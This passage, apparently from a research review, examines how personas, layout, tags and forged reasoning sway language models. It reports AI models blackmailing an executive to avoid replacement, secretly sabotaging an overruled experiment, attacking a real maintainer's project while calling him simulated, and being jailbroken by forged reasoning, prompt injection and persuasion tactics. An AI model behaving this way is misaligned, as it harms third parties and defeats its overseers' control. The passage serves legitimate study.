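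Lampinen and colleagues then gave Gemma the record of a conversation in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which one preaches the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the chatbot's lines appeared as its own earlier turns. In both cases, the margin stayed positive for general questions and turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

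| Questions | With no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For the questions about consciousness, the "correct" answer is that the model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to this objection and produced the larger change.

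When the researchers had a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the margin flipped in the same way. It made little difference here who wrote the words, although post-trained models are more certain when they read their own words than when they read someone else's.

Whether the text was openly fiction mattered much more. After Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about such a civilisation hardly moved. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still a far smaller one than the conversation in which Gemma seemed to speak for itself. This fits the finding that characters in stories lack most of the features that assigned characters share with the Assistant, though the evidence here comes from only two stories.

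### A changed belief or a part

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the network represents what is true according to the part it is playing than that Gemma had come to believe in chakras. Their best evidence is a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. When Gemma read the script as if it were speaking for both sides, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. A person who had been persuaded would not change their mind back every time someone else spoke.

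The flip was also easy to reverse in part. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its own answers. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive again.

Other ways of assigning a character also seem to leave a model's sense of what is true mostly unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues had barely changed it with biographical examples, and they got a similar result when they told a model to play someone with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle, or trained it on sample answers. Open Character Training, a method for instilling a personality more thoroughly, had a larger effect, but still a smaller one than harmful training. These results are consistent with the dramatic flips in Gemma, which affected only what the conversation was about and left general facts in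 place.

A model may also keep using some of its default character while it plays another. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, when a model in a distinctive role is asked whether it wrote a text, it seems to compare the text with what the Assistant, its default character, would have written.

None of this proves that Gemma's beliefs are unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues measured activity after the answer was in the text, so they could not show that the direction they found influences which answer Gemma gives. It is also unclear what else would count as a belief in a system that only ever expresses its knowledge through one character or another. A reasonable test is whether the change lasts after the role ends, and on the evidence so far it mostly doesn't. During the conversation, though, a user who asks about chakras gets the wrong answer whether or not Gemma's beliefs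 have changed.

The flips also make it harder to catch a model lying by reading its internal activity. After the chakra conversation, a lie detector of this kind would have classed Gemma's false statements as true. In a separate test, a push that normally made Gemma answer "yes" more often had the opposite effect after that conversation. The flips were somewhat weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters and barely visible in one with 4 billion, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

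### How far a character's values reach

Researchers can check a model's factual claims against right answers, but to measure a change in its values they have to compare the model in character with the same model out of character. Models' baseline values also differ. In the baseline results of *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a standard questionnaire on moral concerns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harm and care an average rating of 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the average across models was 4.11.

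Assigning a model a character changes its moral verdicts, but the direction differs between models. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models judge narrators who described their own moral dilemmas. GPT-4o blamed the narrator more with any persona than with none. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed the narrator less when given a persona. Asking a model to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent also changed its judgments substantially.

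A persona can change how a model describes itself without reliably changing how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers gave models personas, and the models' answers to personality questionnaires changed as expected. Models given a persona with strong self-control, for example, rated themselves much higher on self-control. But the same personas had little consistent effect on tasks that measured sycophancy and risk-taking. Getting a model to say that it is reckless therefore does not necessarily make it take more risks.

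A model's usual values also show in the fictional characters it plays. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) scored how convincingly models played characters at four levels of morality, from paragons to villains, and found that the less moral the character, the worse the performance. The models did worst with deceitful and manipulative characters, often making them crudely aggressive instead.

*ANIMASK* (2026) separated the character's contribution from the model's. It turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story partway, and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, it also recorded what the model would have done with no character assigned. About three times in four, the character would have accepted the model's own choice. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. The resulting stories were also flatter than the originals and left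 more of their conflicts unresolved.

These timid portrayals of villains seem to conflict with the finding that three models gave harmful answers up to 88.5% of the time when playing characters. The two kinds of test may reward different things. An attack succeeds if the reply contains something harmful, even if the model plays an extremist unconvincingly. Playing a convincing villain requires scheming and deceiving over many scenes, which a model can do badly while still answering a dangerous question in character.

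### When the model thinks that nothing is at stake

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported how models behaved as office agents with control of a company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair. In one version, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use.

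Claude called the situation an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%, and did not decide in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real (about 59 of 107) and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

Nobody had told Claude whether the scenario was real, so this does not show that believing it was real caused the blackmail. Some lines of reasoning may have led Claude both to conclude that it was real and to make the threat. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

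Experiments in which researchers tell the model whether it is being evaluated are better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a certain marker in evaluations. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate a deployed model. The experiment shows that a sentence can control such a response, but not how strongly ordinary models respond, because this model was trained to have that sensitivity.

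*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has models choose between a gamble and a safe option, first with abstract payoffs and then in realistic settings, such as deciding whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop. Researchers who want a choice to seem real can add this kind of detail to make the stakes more vivid, but the detail also gives the model new reasons to be careful. And it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to treat a decision as real.

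Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain the blackmail differently. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. They think Claude therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude (it was called Alex in the original scenarios). It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the different name explains only part of the misbehavior.

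Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, along with documents describing the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was written specifically about blackmail.

Claude behaved better when it called the scenario unreal, which is consistent with the idea that it otherwise followed the conventions of a story, because by "unreal" it may have meant a test. Blackmail is a natural next plot point in a story with a threatened AI and a compromising secret, but a model that recognises a safety test can give the right answer. So when a model thinks nothing is at stake, its behaviour depends on what kind of unreal situation it thinks it is in.

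The original scenarios are now less informative about the newest models. *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent rerun with 22 models from nine developers, found that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had largely stopped misbehaving in them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an AI agent objects to an experiment at its company and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said that this might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to suggest that suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

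A model may also decide that a situation is unreal because that suits what it is already doing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. It described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the test.

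With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task without being asked, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm.

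Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task. If they are right, telling such a model that its targets are real may change its answer to a direct question without changing its actions much.

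In a larger set of simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models attempted to deliver an attack far less often. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better values or had just recognised the kind of situation they were in.

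## Why do labels, layout and writing style change a model's answers?

Replacing a colon with a dash, or printing "no" before "yes", sometimes changes a model's answers, even to moral questions. Unlike telling a model that it is a con artist or that nothing is at stake, these changes give it no information, and people filling in a form would hardly notice them. The style of a passage can also affect whether a model treats it as a user's request, a web page or its own reasoning.

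### The same question in a different layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much layout matters on questions with right answers. Their prompts had labelled parts, such as "Passage" and "Answer". They varied the capital letters in the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing and the way the options were numbered, but kept the wording. For each task, they compared the formats by calculating

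spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random prompt formats, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

No format was best for every model. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the lower-scoring model would win by at least two points in another. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of punctuation.

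Some of this sensitivity has little to do with persuasion, because a new layout may only lead a model to answer in a form that the scoring software can't read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 replies from four chat models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the software could extract an answer. But this can't explain the older results. Sclar and colleagues mainly took whichever valid answer the model gave the highest probability, so there was no reply to misread. In those models, the layout changed which answer was most probable.

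More capable models seem to be less sensitive to how a prompt is presented. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts in plain text and three common markup and data formats. The format affected GPT-4 less, but it still had an effect. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, says that later systems can work with less carefully crafted examples but still react to phrasing, the arrangement of turns and the requested output format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) notes that models become much less sensitive to the order of examples when given hundreds of them.

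Developers can also try to remove this sensitivity through training. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trains models on the same question written as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and an open question. Ordinary instruction training is apparently not enough, since *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models still do worse on valid phrasings they did not see in training.

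Sclar and colleagues also found that the spread between formats tended to be larger when a model's internal activity distinguished the formats more clearly.

### Yes, no and moral advice

Rewording a moral dilemma can change a model's advice even when the choice stays the same. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. The first of its four studies put 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The second used logically equivalent versions and another 474 people.

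The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each question had two opposite versions, such as whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate or to stay in the meeting. A consistent adviser who says "no" to one should say "yes" to the other. People's answers deviated from this by 4.6 percentage points on average. The four models' answers deviated by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, and leaned towards "no", so a model might advise against both leaving and staying.

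The models also strongly preferred doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. People often prefer inaction too, so this looks like an exaggerated human bias. The models' tendency to answer "no" has less of a human parallel, at least in these experiments.

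The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. In this family of models, the biases seem to come from chatbot training rather than from text prediction in general.

The bias towards answering "no" can even override a conclusion the model has just reached. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, but then began its answer with "No", called the sum incorrect, and apologised for the confusion.

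### What pulls on the answer

A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, but it may also favour the word itself or the option printed last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The basic measure compares two questions about the same course of action:

bias = P("yes" to "Do you approve?") + P("yes" to "Do you oppose?") − 1

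A consistent model scores 0, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A model that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1.

Huang calculated the bias once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two results gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off, the bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and Huang's figures imply that it was −0.49 when "no" came first. The effect of the word was therefore (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70, and the effect of position was (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21. These negative values indicate a bias toward the word "no" and toward the option printed last.

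Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B also made it possible to look for what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for affirming whatever the question asks, regardless of the label or order of the options.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Pull of the word | Pull of the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
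| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna had the strongest verdict attachment of any model, but an ordinary yes/no test would make it look almost unbiased. In such a test, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can presumably cancel out. Luna also tended to affirm with other labels, including numbers and symbols, and at every level of reasoning Huang tried.

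Newer models were not consistently less biased. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at maximum reasoning, but with thinking off it responded to the word, the position and the label. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias.

The models may still have stable moral views despite these biases, because the format seems to distort the reported verdict more than the judgement behind it. When Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, the ratings agreed much better across different wordings. In another test, the models stated their decision in their own words, and a separate model classified it. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored, and the results correlated with the numerical ratings at a median of 0.87.

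How much a pull matters depends on how firm that judgement is. In Huang's model, the probability of endorsing a course of action is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) / s))

where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the format, and s describes how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. The sign of m depends on which way the format pulls. Suppose that m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model is exactly undecided, with θ at 0, changing the format moves the probability from 12% to 88%. If θ is 0.6, the probability stays above 98% in both formats. A change of format can thus reverse a close call while leaving a firm position almost untouched.

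### Questionnaires about values, politics and personality

Researchers often measure a model's values with questionnaires designed for people, and a response bias can look like an opinion. Suppose a model has no political views but disagrees with 80% of statements, whatever they say. On a test where agreement always counts as right-wing, it would score 20% and look firmly left-wing. If every statement were reversed, the same model would score 80%. With half the statements reversed, it would score 50%. The personality questions that Bigelow and colleagues used to study many-shot prompting were balanced in this way.

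Balanced wording doesn't remove the effects of labels or order. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined moral tests that had asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" changed the responses. They found that the way the options were presented had distorted the earlier results so much that those results did not support the conclusions drawn about models' morality.

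Huang's review of the field lists studies in which models' survey answers also shifted with the order of the options, their labels and the form of the survey. It describes experiments by researchers who recommend averaging over many formats. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* also cites earlier work that found models' answers to value-laden questions unstable.

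A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" records a position even when the model would otherwise not take one. In the free-text test, Huang's classifiers could record that a model had made no clear commitment. A change in a forced answer is weak evidence that the model was persuaded, unless the change also appears in other formats.

### Whose words are these?

The tags that separate speakers are part of a conversation's format too. Developers train models to treat text in user tags as instructions, and text in tool tags, such as a web page, as information. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in the tool text, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. Ye and colleagues studied why the tags don't prevent this.

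To do so, they needed a measure of whose words a model takes a passage to be. A classifier trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user. Instead they took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the tags around each token from the network's internal activity. The words were the same every time, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. A token's reasoning score is

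P(reasoning | hₜ)

where hₜ is the network's activity at token t.

Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. They kept the words the same but arranged the tags in three ways, and averaged the probe's scores for the passages that had originally been the model's private reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
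|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's words scored only 3% and the assistant's visible replies 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. Yet removing the tags it had learned to detect made almost no difference. When user tags surrounded everything, the probe gave the reasoning passages a 2% chance of being user text. Their style alone had nearly the same effect on the network as reasoning tags, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

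The result also holds for other speakers and other models. In four open models, text written in a user's style scored 84% to 99.7% as user text when it was inside user tags. Inside tool tags, where it should have scored near zero, it still scored 76% to 88%.

Position matters as well as style. The further a token was from the start of the string, the less the network's activity marked it as part of the developer's system instructions, and inserting new system tags did not fix this. This may explain why long system instructions tend to lose their authority.

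### Reasoning the model never did

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without questioning it, because reasoning would otherwise have little point. If it identifies that reasoning by style, it should also trust other text written in that style. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models, which almost always refused the plain requests, complied about 60% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 17% for the most resistant model to over 80% for several others.

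The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries that justified compliance by citing something irrelevant, such as the user's clothes, succeeded 60% of the time, and more plausible ones succeeded 63% of the time. But when another model reworded the forgeries in ordinary language and kept their arguments, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single characteristic phrase cut it by 19%.

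This makes forged reasoning a particularly clear example of a lever, because an argument persuades by its content and the forgeries could work even when their content was absurd. Ye and colleagues argue that the model treats the forged conclusion as one it has already reached, so it does not weigh it as an outside claim. The probe's scores fit this explanation. Forged reasoning scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. The lowest-scoring forgeries succeeded 9% of the time, and the highest-scoring ones succeeded 90% of the time.

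Explicitly warning the models to look out for forged reasoning did little to help. On another set of harmful requests, the warning lowered the attack's success rate against o4-mini from 88% to 83% and left it at 96% against gpt-oss-20b. A warning had been far more effective against many-shot prompts with Claude 2.0. Warning a model about suspicious text helps little if the model treats the text as its own.

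Stating who wrote a passage also has some effect on how a model responds to it. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages with 212 different introductions, 24% of which attributed it to the user. These made up the entire top 5% by user score. Over 1,000 attempts, a model acting as an agent obeyed 2% of the commands with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest.

### Does misreading the speaker cause the obedience?

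A model is more likely to obey when the score is high, but this correlation alone does not prove that it obeys because it has mistaken who is speaking. The style of a forgery could separately raise both the score and the rate of compliance.

Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and found effects that went the same way. To test whether the role signal causes compliance, Mogford then pushed the model's internal activity along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This had little effect on compliance. A direction built specifically to separate successful forgeries from failed ones also had little effect, so the method was too weak to support a conclusion either way.

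Mogford also tried a stronger intervention, replacing the internal activity for a forgery with the activity for its reworded version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much, so Mogford left the question open. Two observations counted against the paper's explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the probe's role directions, and the scores no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. With only 16 harmful questions, neither observation is conclusive.

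One of the paper's authors, who posts as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction measures the role signal but is not itself the cause. He or she argued that the causal claim rests on the web-page experiment, which changed only the introduction to the command. Obedience could not have caused the score, because the researchers measured the score first. A hidden common cause would have to respond to both real tags and a false statement about the speaker, and also affect obedience. Anything that did all of that would more or less be the perceived role. charlescye conceded that the case is harder to make for forged reasoning, since rewording changes many things at once.

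This argument assumes that the introduction affects obedience only through the perceived speaker, but it might also, for example, make a command stand out from the surrounding page. A follow-up experiment in July 2026 provided more direct evidence. Researchers measured the average difference in gpt-oss-20b's activity between commands attributed to the user and the same commands attributed to a tool. Adding this difference to the activity for a tool-attributed command raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the activity for a user-attributed command lowered the rate to almost zero. The researchers ran 50 trials at each strength of this adjustment and used a random adjustment as a control.

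This is good evidence that the model's internal record of who is speaking affects whether it obeys commands in web pages. The direction may still include something besides the speaker, because it comes from the difference between two introductions. The evidence also doesn't settle the dispute over forged reasoning, since nobody has yet isolated a comparable direction for that.

### Resistance through distrust

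The six models that Ye and colleagues attacked were leading systems in late 2025. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), their longer account, updated in June, reports that the newest closed models mostly resist forged reasoning. But Ye and colleagues think these models do so by rejecting text that "doesn't sound like my thinking", and that they still don't read the tags correctly.

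They have not measured this, but their impression fits the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 rarely detected forgeries in its own style. A defence of this kind should have the same weakness. Prompt injection in general also still works some of the time. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 study in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4, and they expect skilled human attackers to succeed more often.

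charlescye suspects that training models to resist such attacks also makes them rely less on their own reasoning. If a model's actions no longer follow from its written reasoning, people who read that reasoning to check on the model will learn less from it.

Models can also mix up who said what when nobody is attacking them. Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and then, in a later turn, treats it as a real instruction from the user. An agent that needs a person's permission before doing something serious could therefore approve its own actions.

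Ye and colleagues speculate that a model might more subtly pick up the tone of text written by someone else, so that an enthusiastic product page makes a shopping agent more enthusiastic about the product. In some early tests, they could influence an agent's purchases through traits such as trust and scepticism, but text about cockroaches on food pages did not put the agent off buying. There is almost no other research on this.

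### Formats that remove the Assistant

In the examples so far, the model still answered as the Assistant, even if it misread who had said what. With some formats, it doesn't write in the Assistant's voice at all. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a cat poem without chat markers, it continued the request as a notebook file. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually behave much like base models when the input isn't a conversation.

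A model can also fail to respond as the Assistant when the chat format is in place. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder programmers use to mark where a program should insert a user's question. Claude replied with many lines of Python code, beginning partway through a program that sends requests to Anthropic's models.

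Anthropic's standard format puts a label for the human before the user's message and one for the Assistant after it. With a placeholder between them, the result is a conversation, but it is also exactly what a programmer would write in a chatbot's source code. Although the labels were all correct, that single word apparently led the model to treat the string as source code and reply by continuing the program.

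Extreme repetition can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a chatbot asked to repeat one word many times may eventually stop and produce text resembling its training data. No helpful person would respond like that, and Marks and colleagues interpret the behavior as the Assistant breaking down, leaving only text prediction.

However, some of the Assistant's preferences persist outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin toss decided which task Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the base model typically gave a probability of about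 50% to the result that led to the preferred task.

The same model also refused to continue a plain document that began as instructions for making a biological weapon, even though the document contained no user, Assistant or request. It changed the subject every time. Post-training must therefore have affected more than what the model writes after an Assistant label, at least for the most dangerous material.

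## Do people have any counterpart to these levers?

Language models give way to many of the tactics that salespeople and fundraisers use on people. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. The tactics, which included authority, flattery and time pressure, came from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers. They asked the model either to insult the user or to help make a restricted drug, and wrote closely matched versions of each request with and without the tactic. For example, the model gave the insult 32% of the time when the user said that somebody who knew nothing about AI had assured them it would help, and 72% of the time when the assurance was credited to a famous AI developer. Across all the tactics, compliance rose from 33% to 72%.

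*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations about regulated drugs, the tactics raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learn these reactions from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and from human raters who reward agreeable answers.

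Models and people share many weaknesses. The levers described so far are supposed to be peculiar to models, but psychologists have found surprisingly close counterparts to some of them in people.

### Getting someone to take a first step

Commitment was among the strongest of the seven tactics. GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk 19% of the time when asked directly, but every time if it had first agreed to call the user a bozo. In the larger experiment, having first complied with an easier request raised the rate from 47% to 83%.

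People are more likely to agree to a large request if they have already agreed to a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request. The usual explanation is that people who agree to a small favour start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

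A model might be doing something similar, but its first reply is also an example in the prompt, and examples make similar answers more likely even without commitment. The conversations without the tactic contained no such example, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

Another difference is that Freedman and Fraser had to get people to accept the small sign, whereas a developer can use a prefill or a fabricated turn to write the model's first step for it. Doing the same to a person would require convincing her that she had already said something she hadn't.

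### Forging a person's answer

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one, and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even counting everything they mentioned afterwards.

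The participants who did not notice that the faces had been switched explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly invented a reason for a forged answer about waking a niece.

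Few people care much which stranger's face they picked, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people in a park a survey with a lightly glued slip of paper over some of the statements. When participants turned the page, the slip came off and revealed statements with the opposite meaning next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed with banning mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People with strong opinions noticed more often, but even those who had chosen the most extreme rating missed about a third of the reversals.

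Some of these changes last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a tablet that moved people's answers on political questions to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a few minutes later, 73% of their ratings on those issues had crossed to the other side. A week later 41% were still on the other side, compared with 12% for answers the tablet had left alone. The immediate shift was larger when the researchers asked people to argue for the altered answer instead of just reading it out. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

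The evidence on voting is mixed. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, researchers replaced people's survey answers with a set that favoured the rival coalition (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered result on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 millimetres in a control group. But a study in Argentina found no change in voting intentions (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of their original opinion evidently remained.

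### Did they really not notice?

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs again, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they had not mentioned.

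Nine of the ten people who never spoke up had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is largely a reluctance to report. Their results make the most dramatic reading of the earlier studies hard to accept, but they don't explain why people would still hold an altered opinion a week later. Someone who knew that a tablet had changed her answer would have little reason to do so.

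How much people let pass varies enormously with the task:

| Study | What the researchers altered | Let pass at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | 87% |
| Hall and colleagues | Answers on election issues | 78% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 59% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Political opinions | 52% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between photographs | 44% |

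Opus 4.5 missed most forgeries of its own preferences, and many people did too. Models, like people, also noticed more replaced messages than they reported, and they almost never mentioned one unless somebody asked.

### The same trick on fifteen models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both people and models for choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written replies and then had to justify their choices, but sometimes the reply they had rejected was presented as the one they chose. They failed to object to 91% of these swaps. Fifteen models made similar comparisons and gave their reasons. The user then calmly thanked them for choosing the other reply. Nine of the models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

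The models were fooled much less often than the people, but their task was easier because their real answers were still in the text. They only had to look back, while the people had to remember. When Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the others changed less, and six still caught nearly every false statement. A closer equivalent of the card trick would replace the model's first answer itself, as a fabricated turn does.

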